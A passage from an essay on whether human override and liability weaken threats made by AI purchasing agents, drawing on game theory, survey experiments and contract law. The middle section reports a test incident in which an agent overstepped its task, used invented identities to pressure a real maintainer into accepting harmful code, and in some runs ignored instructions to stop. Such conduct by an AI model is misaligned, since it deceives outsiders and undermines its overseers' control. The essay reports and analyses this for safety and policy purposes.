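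The difference between the last two rows is large enough to detect with a few dozen negotiations. Effects on the agent itself would be harder to detect. The experiment would need about 225 negotiations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one Wang and colleagues found when they made the agent responsible. It would need about 700 to detect the smaller rise they found when they made the user responsible.

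## Judging whether a threat would survive human control

When the manufacturer's agent threatens to spread false reports unless the price falls, the supplier needs to know whether the agent usually does what it says, how likely a manager is to step in before the reports go out, and whether that manager would want to stop them.

### What to ask when a threat arrives

The supplier should first ask the manufacturer whether it authorized the threat, using a phone number or address that the agent doesn't control. If the manufacturer says it didn't, it can call off the attack without looking weak, because it never made the threat itself. Asking may also alert a manager who hasn't read the agent's messages and so has had no reason to override the agent.

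If the manufacturer confirms the threat, its power to override the agent protects the supplier much less, because the manufacturer may want the attack to happen. If it doesn't answer, the supplier should repeat the question in writing. A manufacturer that knows about the threat and takes the lower price anyway will find it harder to argue later that the agent acted without permission.

Even a manufacturer that wants to stop the agent may be too slow. The supplier should ask who can suspend the agent, how long that takes and whether anyone is on duty at weekends. It should also ask what the agent can do without approval. An agent that can draft a public statement but not publish it is much less dangerous than one with its own social media accounts.

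The supplier should also work out what the manufacturer would lose by letting the attack proceed. As in the numerical model, a shell company would lose far less than a manufacturer with assets a court can reach.

Good answers to these questions do little to protect the supplier if the agent acts before anyone checks on it. A supplier could be attacked by the agent of a wealthy, well-known firm whose managers would be horrified, because they read the agent's messages only once a week. A threat at least gives the supplier some notice, unlike a silent attack. If the agent demands an answer within ten minutes, or insists that the supplier tell nobody, the supplier should suspect that a manager who saw the threat would cancel it.

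### Nuclear threats with and without a human decision

The most direct evidence on whether removing human control strengthens a threat concerns nuclear weapons. In *Out of the Loop*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) ran three survey experiments in Britain about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Respondents first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin that NATO must not use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, and then a version in which he explicitly threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon.

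In one form of this explicit threat, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order.

In the first study, 800 UK adults put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when the launch was automatic than when Putin would decide. They were also more reluctant to defy the automatic threat, with 20% strongly opposed to doing so, compared with 10.9% for the threat Putin controlled.

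The wording may have exaggerated the difference. Respondents had read that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision, but a real system might well include an override. In a second study of about 1,060 adults, Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence and the matching one about Putin. People still found the automatic threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant. The automatic version still described the response as completely automated and didn't mention an override, so the study doesn't show how people would react to a threat they knew someone could stop.

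The third study gave the revised wording to 117 members of the UK Parliament, who each read both forms of the threat in random order. They rated the chance of nuclear use nearly the same with an automatic launch (39.1%) as with a human decision (38.5%), but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automatic threat.

### Giving in to a threat that is no more credible

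The MPs backed away from the automatic threat even though they thought it no more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automatic system, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of a terrible outcome is reason enough to play safe.

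The supplier could react the same way. Suppose nobody is liable, and the supplier thinks there is a 20% chance of an attack that would cost it $200,000. Resisting has an expected cost of $40,000, which is less than the $50,000 price cut, so the supplier resists. Now suppose it thinks the chance is equally likely to be zero or 40%. The average is still 20%, so a supplier that goes by averages still resists. A more cautious supplier might plan for the 40% chance and give in, because the expected cost would then be $80,000.

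Liability would protect even the cautious supplier in this example. An attack would cost it $120,000 after the damages it could expect to recover, so at a 40% chance of attack, the expected cost of defiance would be only $48,000.

Schwartz and Horowitz's other explanation is political. MPs may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they backed down if they could point to an unprecedented automatic launch system. Similarly, a purchasing manager might find it easier to tell the board that the supplier gave in to an uncontrollable machine than to an aggressive customer.

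The MPs might also have expected an automatic system to do more damage. The survey asked how likely Russia was to use at least one nuclear weapon, but not how many it would use or whether anyone could stop it after the first. In the first study, perceived credibility accounted for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on people's willingness to defy the threat, so something else probably influenced them too.

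The result for MPs is fairly fragile, however. Nine percent of 117 is only about ten people, and the difference was 0.18 points on the original seven-point scale. The second study found the opposite pattern, with a clear difference in credibility and no significant difference in willingness to defy. Together, the studies suggest that automation can make threats more effective, but they don't establish how.

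### How far a firm's agent resembles a nuclear threat

A government that automates a nuclear launch and a manufacturer that leaves its agent unsupervised both take the decision away from people who would suffer from carrying out the threat. In that respect the experiments support the thesis. But they provide no evidence about whether liability weakens a threat, because they compared only two of the four kinds of principal in the numerical model, one with an override and one without, and neither was liable. A lawsuit over a nuclear strike would not worry Putin, and NATO might retaliate whether a person or a computer had launched the weapon.

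The effect was also much smaller than the model predicts. An override without liability cut the threat's credibility by 54 points in the model, but the corresponding difference was 12.3 points among the public in the first study and less than one point among MPs. The most likely reason is that respondents thought Putin might well choose to carry out his threat, whereas the model's manager has almost nothing to gain from an attack.

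The supplier also knows much less than the survey respondents, who read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the launch system was switched on. A supplier usually has only the agent's messages to go on. Schwartz and Horowitz note that uncertainty about whether the system is on could make an automated threat less effective. The launch system in the survey followed a fixed rule, whereas an AI agent might drop its threat or do something worse that it never mentioned.

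### Pressure that nobody authorized

An agent can also coerce someone without its principal's approval, as happened in July 2026 during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had to solve problems such as finding protected data in a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the internet.

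In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

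AISI classed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people through deception. It is relevant to the supplier because the agent pressured an outsider in ways its principal hadn't requested or approved, although this wasn't strictly a threat. AISI had neither told the agent to deceive anyone nor specifically told it not to.

AISI also had the power to stop the agent and, as an institute that exists to make AI safer, a strong reason to keep its own tests from endangering the public. Staff shut down all the runs within an hour after its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. But the unauthorized behavior had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had arranged to watch the agents as they worked.

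The maintainer had no way of knowing that a government institute, AISI, could switch off the accounts demanding approval, so AISI's override did not weaken the pressure while it lasted. The protection came from the maintainer's own caution. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and rested on "human vigilance".

The test conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards the developers normally use to block cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to think that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended task. We therefore can't infer from the incident how often a commercial purchasing agent would behave like this. But such an agent also needs internet access and a way to contact outsiders, and its principal may give it a savings target that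 it can't reach honestly.

### Telling the agent to stop

AISI later investigated whether the agent would have behaved differently if it had known more about its target. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation and added evidence to the agent's notes that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. This didn't make Mythos 5 less likely to attack. But when the researchers asked it separately, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person.

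Telling the agent that its threat would hurt a real business may therefore achieve nothing. Asking whether it would really carry out the threat may produce a reassuring answer that doesn't predict what it will do. The supplier's time is better spent contacting the manufacturer.

The manufacturer may not be able to stop the agent just by telling it to stop. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They put the instruction in a summary of the agent's earlier work, but an operator would more often put it in the main instructions, which the agent might follow more reliably.

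Suppose that a manager steps in 90% of the time but can only tell the agent to stop, and that the agent ignores this 12% of the time. The chance of an attack rises from the model's 6% to 0.06 + (0.9 × 0.12) = 16.8%. The supplier should still resist. But the 12% estimate comes from only 25 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 31%. The chance of an attack would then be about 34%. Defiance would cost the supplier about $41,000 if the manufacturer is liable, so the supplier would still resist the demand for $50,000. If the manufacturer isn't liable, defiance would cost about $68,000, and the supplier would give in. An override that cuts off the agent's access to its accounts avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

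Newer Anthropic models behave better in tests, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether they have become safer or just better at recognizing tests. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Claude Opus 5.5. The newer models also suspected much more often that their behavior was being tested. A supplier shouldn't dismiss a threat only because the agent runs on a model with good test results.

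### Looking in time

AISI's one-hour response shows that people can stop an agent quickly once they know there is a problem. How often they check can matter more than how fast they respond. Suppose the purchasing agent needs six hours to prepare and publish its false reports, and a manager needs one hour to stop it. The manager has to notice the attack within the first five hours. If the manager checks once a day and the attack is equally likely to start at any time, the chance of catching it in time is 5 ÷ 24, or about 21%. Checking every eight hours raises the chance to 5 ÷ 8, or about 63%.

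Daily checks therefore fall short of the model's thresholds for resisting, which are 31% if the manufacturer is liable and 58% if it isn't. Checks every eight hours exceed both. If the agent could publish the reports within an hour of starting, no schedule of checks would stop it, so the manufacturer would have to require approval before publication.

The manager also has to recognize the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for concluding that its target was part of the simulation. They add that, in a separate incident at Anthropic, similar reasoning would probably have kept an automated monitor from flagging the model's conduct. A manager who reads only the purchasing agent's summary might learn that it had "shared quality concerns about a supplier" and see nothing wrong.

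Later checks can reveal how much damage an agent has done, but they can't prevent it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four other incidents in which its models had reached outside systems without authorization during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It then used Claude to review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A search like this can help find victims and decide what to fix, but it would give a supplier that has already lost its customers little beyond evidence for a lawsuit.

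AISI responded to its own incident by pausing its riskiest cybersecurity tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its testing after it tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring them while they run. A manufacturer that has made similar changes gives its supplier a much better reason to resist a threat than one that only promises to look into complaints.

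### Whether the supplier knows about the override

Schelling pointed out that a loophole weakens a threat only if the threatened party can see it. Even a fully reliable override can therefore fail to protect a supplier that doesn't know about it. The supplier accepts the manufacturer's lower price to avoid an attack that a manager would have cancelled, and the manufacturer never has to act on its threat.

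The table shows how the supplier fares when it judges the override correctly and when it doesn't. It uses the model's figures for a liable manufacturer, in thousands of dollars.

| Chance a manager stops the attack in time | Chance the supplier assumes | What the supplier does | Expected cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Resists | 7.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | Yields | 50 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | Resists | 57.6 |
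| 0.2 | 0.2 | Yields | 50 |

Failing to recognize a good override costs the supplier $42,800 on average, while trusting a bad one costs it $7,600 more than giving in. Trusting a bad override becomes much more expensive if the manufacturer isn't liable, because defiance would then cost $96,000. A supplier that can't tell whether it could win in court should therefore be more cautious about assuming that someone will stop the agent.

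A manufacturer that doesn't want its agent to make threats has good reason to tell suppliers how to report them and how quickly it can act, while one that benefits from the threats has reason to hide its override or exaggerate the agent's independence. The supplier shouldn't take either kind of statement on trust, but it can ask for a demonstration. If the manufacturer says it can suspend the agent at any time, the supplier can ask it to do so for an hour while they discuss the threat, and check whether the agent stops replying. A manufacturer that refuses may be unable to stop its agent, or may not want to. A successful pause is better evidence than a promise of supervision, though it doesn't guarantee that someone will always be monitoring the agent.

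## Checking for cases where the asymmetry fails or reverses

So far, the supplier has mostly faced a threat to break the law, from a manufacturer with little to gain by attacking and a lot to lose in court. If any of these conditions changes, an accountable principal can make a threat more believable. Having an accountable principal may also make some promises more reliable than they should be.

### Threats the law allows

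Suppose that instead of mentioning false reports, the agent writes, "Cut your prices by $50,000 or we will buy nothing from you next year." No contract obliges the manufacturer to buy, so a court would award the supplier nothing, and *L* in the model is zero. Losing the business would cost the supplier $200,000. Switching to another supplier would cost the manufacturer $10,000, but its other suppliers are watching, and a reputation for toughness is worth $30,000. A manager who reviews the threat will therefore carry it out, as with the false reports when toughness was worth this much and nobody was liable. The threat's credibility is again 0.96, and the supplier gives in to avoid an average loss of $192,000.

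An agent without an accountable principal would carry out the same threat only 60% of the time and could demand at most $120,000, compared with $192,000 for the accountable manufacturer. Accountability strengthens the threat here, which is the opposite of what the thesis predicts. An anonymous agent also can't make some lawful threats, because courts normally require claimants to give their names.

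The asymmetry reverses only if there is a motive to carry out the threat as well as legal permission to do so. If toughness were worth only $5,000, the manager would keep buying from the supplier, and the threat's credibility would fall to 0.06.

Many lawful threats are harmless, and some are useful. Schelling points out that every commercial offer carries an implicit threat of "no sale". The thesis depends on a lawful threat, because the manufacturer keeps its promises partly to avoid a lawsuit. Anything that made lawful threats less credible in general would weaken promises too.

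The manufacturer in the example would lose $10,000 by leaving and would stay if it couldn't threaten to leave. The Harvard law professor Elhauge calls threats of this kind contrived, but argues that they can still be credible because making one changes what the speaker will do later. Once the manufacturer has threatened to leave, concern for its reputation gives it a reason to follow through.

Having another customer is the supplier's best protection. If it could sell most of the parts elsewhere and would lose only $40,000 if the threat were carried out, defiance would cost it $38,400 on average, so it would refuse the $50,000 price cut.

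The law also bans some threats to do lawful things. An agent might learn something embarrassing but legal about the supplier's founder and demand a discount for keeping quiet. Even if publishing the secret would be lawful, the demand may well be blackmail. *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality* (Shavell, 1993) defends this rule because it lets people act freely without fear of having to pay for silence. The penalty gives a firm good reason to prevent its agent from making the threat, but it gives a manager less reason to call off the disclosure afterwards, since the agent has already committed the offense.

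The exception still applies despite these limits. An accountable principal can weaken unlawful threats, but there is no general reason to expect it to weaken lawful ones.

### A reputation for retaliation

Gauthier suspected that a policy of retaliation is worthwhile only against people who are less than fully rational. Game theorists had already run into a similar problem in *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974), where a chain store faces a possible competitor in each of several towns, one after another. If a competitor opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. It seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few competitors to frighten the rest.

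But in the last town the chain has no later competitors to frighten, so it will share the market. The competitor there knows this and opens a store regardless of what happened earlier. A price war in the second-to-last town would therefore achieve nothing, so the chain shares that market too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so the chain never fights. Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement" between game theory and plausible behavior, and thought that explaining what people actually do would require a theory of limited rationality.

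A little doubt about a chain's motives can be enough to make its threat of a price war credible. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) supposed that competitors can't rule out that the chain enjoys price wars. A chain that doesn't enjoy them then has a reason to fight anyway, because sharing a market even once would reveal its true preference.

Suppose a competitor gains $50,000 if the chain shares the market and loses $50,000 if the chain fights. The last competitor stays out only if it thinks the chance that the chain enjoys fighting is more than one in two. For the competitor before it, the threshold is one in four, then one in eight, then one in sixteen. If the competitors start by thinking the chance is one in ten, none opens until three towns are left. With 200 towns, the chain keeps its monopoly in the first 197 without a price war.

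*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reaches much the same result from a different doubt, which is whether the firm follows a fixed rule of always fighting. In one of its examples, newcomers have fairly good alternatives and think there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a rule. A firm that always fights will then face at most four newcomers, however many markets it has. A supplier could easily believe that an AI agent follows a fixed rule, so this doubt may be more common with software than with people.

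Milgrom and Roberts also found that a reputation is worth more when a firm can use it more often and sooner. An agent that bargains with two hundred suppliers gives the manufacturer many chances to use its reputation. A well-known manufacturer can also build a reputation more easily than an anonymous agent that appears under a new name each time, which can't build one at all. If suppliers would take a single retreat as proof of weakness, a manager has a strong reason not to use the override.

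Liability may not be enough to prevent this. In the model, spreading false reports costs the manufacturer $90,000 when it is liable, and each price cut is worth $50,000, so the attack is profitable if it frightens two more suppliers into cutting their prices. If the manufacturer wants everyone to know who did it, the supplier's case becomes much easier to prove. With enforcement certain, the attack costs $110,000 and has to frighten three. If each frightened supplier also has an even chance of getting its money back in court, the attack has to frighten five. A manufacturer with two hundred suppliers might well frighten that many. Damages that cover only one victim's loss are too low to deter a firm that profits from many suppliers, so courts would have to add a penalty.

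The economist Dal Bó describes a worse case, a corrupt judge who builds a reputation by giving defendants who don't pay bribes harsher sentences than they deserve. Everyone knows who the judge is, and she has complete control over the sentence. But she usually isn't liable, because the legal system generally protects judges from lawsuits over their rulings.

### Whether anyone punishes a retreat

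These models assume that backing down badly damages a reputation. Political scientists have looked for a related penalty, called an audience cost, which a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and not carrying it out. If voters punish empty threats, accountability should make a democratic leader's threats more credible.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for cases where the public punished a leader for backing down from a threat, and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to leave a way out. Voters cared more about whether a policy was sensible than about whether it matched what the leader had said. Even in the Suez crisis of 1956, with its clear ultimatum and show of force, they found that the public didn't punish the retreat.

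Other evidence points the other way. Snyder and Borghard describe survey experiments by Michael Tomz in which people disapproved of leaders who failed to follow through, even after he accounted for their views on the policy. Snyder and Borghard reply that a survey draws attention to the broken threat in a way that the news may not. Another objection is that leaders who would face severe punishment for bluffing don't bluff, so the punishment never appears in the record. Snyder and Borghard answer that some leaders do get caught and we can see what happens to them. This answer is only partly convincing, because the leaders who get caught may be the ones who had the least to fear.

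The history is weaker evidence about the manufacturer than it first seems, because a chain store's reputation is with its next competitor, while audience costs come from voters at home. The manufacturer's shareholders probably resemble those voters and would be happy for it to drop a threat that had become expensive. Its other suppliers might still see it as weak.

Snyder and Borghard mention another survey, in which audience costs shrank dramatically when a president could point to new information to justify backing down. A firm with an AI agent has an even better excuse, since it can say that nobody authorized the threat. That excuse becomes less convincing if the same agent keeps making the same threat.

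### When a trustworthy firm makes a threat work

An accountable principal could strengthen an AI's threat by making it more believable that the AI won't harm a supplier who pays, because the supplier will pay only if paying makes the harm less likely.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) tested this in a survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about a hypothetical crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to some disputed islands and threatened to put pressure on American forces if it refused. Some read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had gone back to demand more. When China had kept the deal, respondents were about 13% less willing to resist. These respondents considered its threat no more credible, but were more confident that it would leave American forces alone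 if the United States complied.

The survey also varied which country was stronger in the region. A stronger China made the threat more credible and the assurance less credible, although the effect on the assurance was about half as large. The respondents were ordinary citizens judging an imaginary case, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to business. But the problem is familiar to small suppliers with one very large customer, who may suspect that a price cut this year will lead to another demand next year.

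Ransomware shows what happens when the assurance is missing. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, describes the 2017 WannaCry attack, which locked files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to unlock them. The threat was credible, since the damage had already begun. But victims had little reason to think paying would unlock their files, and after a week only about 300 had paid. Some of the others presumably had backups, so mistrust can't be the only reason so few paid.

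The book gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies. The threatener may have tied several demands to one punishment, so meeting only one doesn't prevent it. Someone the threatener can't control may carry out the punishment anyway. Or the concession may reveal something that leads the threatener to demand more. A manufacturer that controls its agent can deal with the first two problems much better than an agent acting alone, because it can put a single demand in writing and use its override to make sure the agent doesn't punish a supplier that complies.

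Suppose an unsupervised agent would stop buying from the supplier 60% of the time if the supplier refused a price cut and 40% of the time if the supplier agreed. Agreeing would save the supplier 0.2 × $200,000 = $40,000 on average, which isn't worth a $50,000 price cut. An accountable manufacturer might stop buying 96% of the time after a refusal and only 2% of the time after an agreement, so agreeing would save the supplier $188,000 on average. The manufacturer could also make its assurance enforceable by signing a contract to keep buying.

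An assurance of holding back once paid is most valuable to a threatener that would gain from doing the harm. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) studies a threatener that can't commit itself to carry out a threat or to hold back after being paid. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, the victim won't pay. If the threatener would gain, the victim has to worry that it will go ahead even after a payment. In a version of the model with a fixed number of rounds, the victim pays nothing and the threatener does the harm. A manufacturer that also competes with its supplier might be in this position, and a reputation for honesty would help it get paid.

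An assurance doesn't make a threat work if the supplier doesn't believe the threat. Even with a perfect assurance, a supplier that gave in to a liable manufacturer's threat of false reports would pay $50,000 to avoid an average loss of $7,200. The law against false reports protects the supplier whether it pays or not. The assurance therefore matters mainly when the threat is already credible for another reason, such as being lawful or part of a profitable policy.

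A trustworthy manufacturer also can't give assurances on behalf of anyone else. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to a $10,000 demand may cost much more than $10,000, because it can encourage other people to make threats. A supplier that yields to one customer may soon face threats from its other customers.

### Promises nobody should be able to rely on

Reliable promises can also hurt people who aren't part of the deal. Suppose the manufacturer's sales agent and a competitor's agent promise each other not to sell below a certain price. If both promises are credible, the two companies' customers pay more. Kreps and Wilson list maintaining a cartel among the things that reputation makes possible.

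Most countries ban agreements like this, and their courts won't enforce them, so *D* in the model is zero. Suppose undercutting the competitor would bring the manufacturer $40,000 and cost it $20,000 in reputation with the competitor. A manager will undercut, so the promise has a credibility of only 0.06. An agent that nobody could override would keep the promise 60% of the time, making it a much more reliable cartel partner. An accountable principal therefore reduces the credibility of this kind of promise, just as it does for an unlawful threat.

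The manager might still keep the promise if the cartel were profitable enough. If breaking the promise would cost $60,000 in future profits, its credibility would rise to 0.96 unless the manager expected to pay more than $20,000 in fines for taking part. The expected fines depend on how likely the authorities are to discover the cartel, and they may have difficulty doing so if two agents reach an understanding that no manager has read.

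Firms that can't enforce a cartel agreement in court can maintain the cartel in other ways. Schelling mentions lobbying for a law that sets minimum prices, exchanging shares, and redesigning products to be unsuitable for each other's markets. Courts can therefore only partly prevent cartels by refusing to enforce their agreements.

### Promises made under threat

The ability to make a binding promise can be dangerous for the person who has it. Schelling's example is the secret ballot. A voter who can't prove how he voted can't sell his vote, but nobody can usefully threaten him over it either. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Schelling thought the law less strange than it looks, because pirates gain little by threatening people who don't dare to pay them.

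The supplier doesn't have this protection, because it is an ordinary company whose signature binds it. If the agent frightens it into signing a contract for a year of lower prices, the manufacturer will want a court to enforce that contract. The supplier could argue duress, which lets someone out of a contract signed because of a wrongful threat that left no real choice. According to *Duress as Rent Seeking* (Seidenfeld and Mungan, 2024), threats to commit a crime or a civil wrong clearly count as wrongful, but courts have no coherent account of which other threats do. The threat of false reports should qualify, but a threat to stop buying is much less certain to.

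To cancel the contract afterwards, the supplier must have had no real choice but to sign. If the supplier could have ended the danger by phoning a manager, a court might decide that it should have done so instead. The override that makes resistance safer may therefore make the contract harder to cancel, which gives the supplier another reason to contact the manufacturer before agreeing to anything.

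The duress doctrine can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2004) consider threats to refuse to deal. Suppose the supplier has agreed to deliver parts worth $100,000 to the manufacturer for $60,000, and rising metal prices push the supplier's costs to $75,000. It would lose $15,000 by delivering but only $5,000 by breaking the contract, because it has few assets. It truthfully says it won't deliver for less than $72,000. The manufacturer would gain $28,000 by paying that price, far more than the $5,000 it could recover in court. But if the supplier expects a judge to restore the old price later, it won't deliver at all.

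Schelling described a version of this problem in which a kidnapper wants to release his prisoner and the prisoner wants to promise not to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar therefore want courts to enforce the agreement if the threat was credible. In *Credible Coercion* (2004), they accept that canceling an agreement helps the victim if the threat was a bluff, or if the law can deter such threats. Both conditions hold for the false reports when the manufacturer is liable, so the supplier should be able to cancel the price cut.

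Their test seems too generous to someone who has invested in becoming credible. A firm might build an agent that nobody can override so that suppliers will believe its threats. Seidenfeld and Mungan (2015) argue in *Investments to Make Threats Credible, Rent-Seeking, and Duress* that victims should be able to cancel agreements that result from investments made only to transfer wealth. Building an agent for extortion fits that description well. Letting suppliers cancel would give the firm less reason to build the agent, although a supplier facing an existing agent might still prefer to pay.

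### Losing the power to deter

If the manufacturer's agent can't make threats, suppliers may take advantage of the manufacturer. Suppose a supplier sends a batch with $3,000 worth of faulty parts. Suing would cost the manufacturer $5,000 and recover only $2,400 on average, so the supplier expects not to be sued. If two hundred suppliers each do this once a year, the manufacturer loses $600,000 a year.

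A threat to spread false reports wouldn't have helped the manufacturer much, because the suppliers should know that a liable firm would probably not carry it out. The manufacturer therefore gives up very little by forbidding its agent to make unlawful threats. Such threats are more valuable to a firm that no court can reach, and that firm's suppliers are the ones who most need protection from them.

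Lawful threats can provide most of the deterrence instead. The manufacturer can usually refuse to pay for the faulty parts, and it can stop ordering. It can also build a reputation for suing. Suing the first supplier would lose the manufacturer $2,600 on average, but it would more than recover that loss if the suit deterred just one other supplier from sending $3,000 worth of faulty parts. The chain-store models therefore also apply to a firm that defends itself within the law.

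Courts are a good substitute for threats when the manufacturer knows who harmed it, can prove what happened, and can collect the money before the loss ruins it. If a supplier is a judgment-proof shell company, the manufacturer can inspect the parts before paying. Neither a lawsuit nor a threat works against an anonymous hacker it can't find. The manufacturer mainly lacks a substitute for threats against an opponent it could find and hurt but couldn't sue, such as a state body with legal immunity. It may be able to refuse to do business with that body, but this is a weak threat if the body has plenty of other sellers to choose from.

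More power to threaten might not make the manufacturer safer. Kreps and Wilson also studied a case in which each side is unsure of the other and has a reputation to protect. The result is a game of chicken, in which each side accepts losses in the hope that the other will give up first. Two companies whose agents can both retaliate could lose a lot of money this way.

The table shows how much of each exception remains after the replies.

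| Exception | Best reply | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful threats | The supplier may have other customers, and the law bans some of these threats, such as blackmail | Yes |
| Retaliation policies | Liability makes an unlawful reputation expensive, and a firm can blame its agent when it backs down | Yes, for firms with many targets, unless courts add penalties |
| No-harm assurance | It can't help a threat that nobody believes | Only if the threat is already credible |
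| Price-fixing promises | Courts won't enforce them, and regulators can fine the firms | Only if the cartel is very profitable or well hidden |
| Promises made under threat | The victim can cancel the agreement for duress | Mainly if the threat is lawful, or the threatener would really carry it out |
| Lost deterrence | Lawsuits and refusals to deal can replace unlawful threats | Only against opponents that courts can't reach in time or at all |

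## Designing agents whose promises bind and whose threats do not

A manufacturer that wants suppliers to rely on its purchasing agent has to decide who pays if the agent breaks a promise, what the agent may promise, who can release it from a promise, and what it may threaten. The first question is who pays, because even a perfect record of a promise is of little use to a supplier that can't collect from anyone.

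### The firm, a bond or an insurer

The simplest choice is for the manufacturer to answer for the agent in its own name. This costs nothing to set up, and the managers who can override the agent work for the company that pays. But the supplier bears the risk that the manufacturer will be insolvent or hard to sue when the promise falls due.

A bond reduces that risk. The manufacturer deposits money with a bank, which pays the supplier if the manufacturer breaks its promise. The minimum size follows from the condition under which the manager in the numerical model keeps a promise:

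*D* ≥ (*c* − *R*) / *q*

*D* is now the bond, *c* the cost of keeping the promise, *R* the reputation at stake and *q* the chance that the supplier can collect the bond. Suppose keeping the promise costs $40,000 and the manufacturer has no reputation to lose. The bond must be at least $50,000 if the supplier has an 80% chance of collecting, and $80,000 if it has a 50% chance. At exactly these amounts the manager does equally well by keeping or breaking the promise, so a real bond should be slightly larger. A reputation worth $20,000 would halve both minimums.

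A bond that deters the manager may not cover the supplier's loss. At an 80% chance of collecting, a $50,000 bond pays $40,000 on average, less than the tooling cost. Covering the tooling takes a $62,500 bond, and covering the full value of the order takes $100,000. Bigger bonds tie up more money, and courts in many countries won't enforce a sum far above the loss it is meant to cover. If the chance of collecting is below 50%, the bond needed to deter the manager exceeds the $80,000 the order is worth to the supplier. Better records and a quick arbitrator would then be a better investment than a bigger bond.

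The supplier shouldn't be able to collect the bond just by asking, because it could then threaten to do so unless the manufacturer paid more for parts. An arbitrator should first check whether the manufacturer placed the order by the agreed date.

Insurance also gives the supplier someone to collect from, but it deters the manager less than a bond does, because the insurer bears most of the loss, whereas a forfeited bond is the manufacturer's own money. Suppose an insurer paid all $60,000 in damages from the original model. By canceling, the manager would save $40,000 and lose only the $20,000 in reputation, so the promise's credibility would fall from 0.96 to 0.06. Counting compensation, the promise would still be worth $49,920 to the supplier, just less than the cost of the tooling. To deter the manager from canceling, the policy would have to make the manufacturer pay at least the first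 $25,000 of a claim, or $50,000 if it had no reputation to lose.

### What insurers cover so far

Many insurance policies used to cover AI losses by default because they didn't mention AI. According to *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a note to policyholders from the law firm Fenwick, insurers have been adding AI exclusions ahead of 2026 renewals. Because they do this separately for each type of policy, a company with several policies can find that none fully covers an AI loss.

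Other insurers have started to sell cover specifically for AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that Lloyd's of London introduced a product in 2025 for losses from hallucinations, which are falsehoods an AI makes up. Fortune (2025) described AIUC, a startup that sets standards for agents, audits them, and offers insurance priced according to how safe they are.

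In January 2027, Cowbell, an American insurer, will start selling a policy for businesses that use AI agents. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that the policy covers incidents in which an agent exceeds its authority or acts without required approval. That could help the manufacturer recover money its agent wrongly paid out. But the third-party claims it lists are for discrimination, copyright or trademark infringement, injury and property damage, not for a supplier's losses on useless tooling.

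Cowbell's policy may also cover fines and punitive damages where the law permits, which could make threats more credible. In the model, an attack costs a liable manufacturer $90,000, but only $10,000 if an insurer pays the damages. Insurers usually refuse to pay for harm that a customer intended, so a manager who knowingly allowed an attack would probably lose coverage, while one who never read the agent's messages might keep it.

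Insurers can deal with this by making supervision a condition of cover. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million in 2026, plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions in advance, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Such an insurer would have good reason to stop an attack it would have to pay for, but no such reason to make sure an order went out unless it also covered broken promises.

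Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* warns of disputes in which a business blames an agent's developer and the developer says the business set the agent up wrongly. The manufacturer should therefore agree to pay the supplier first and argue with its insurers and the developer afterwards.

### Letting the AI own property and make contracts

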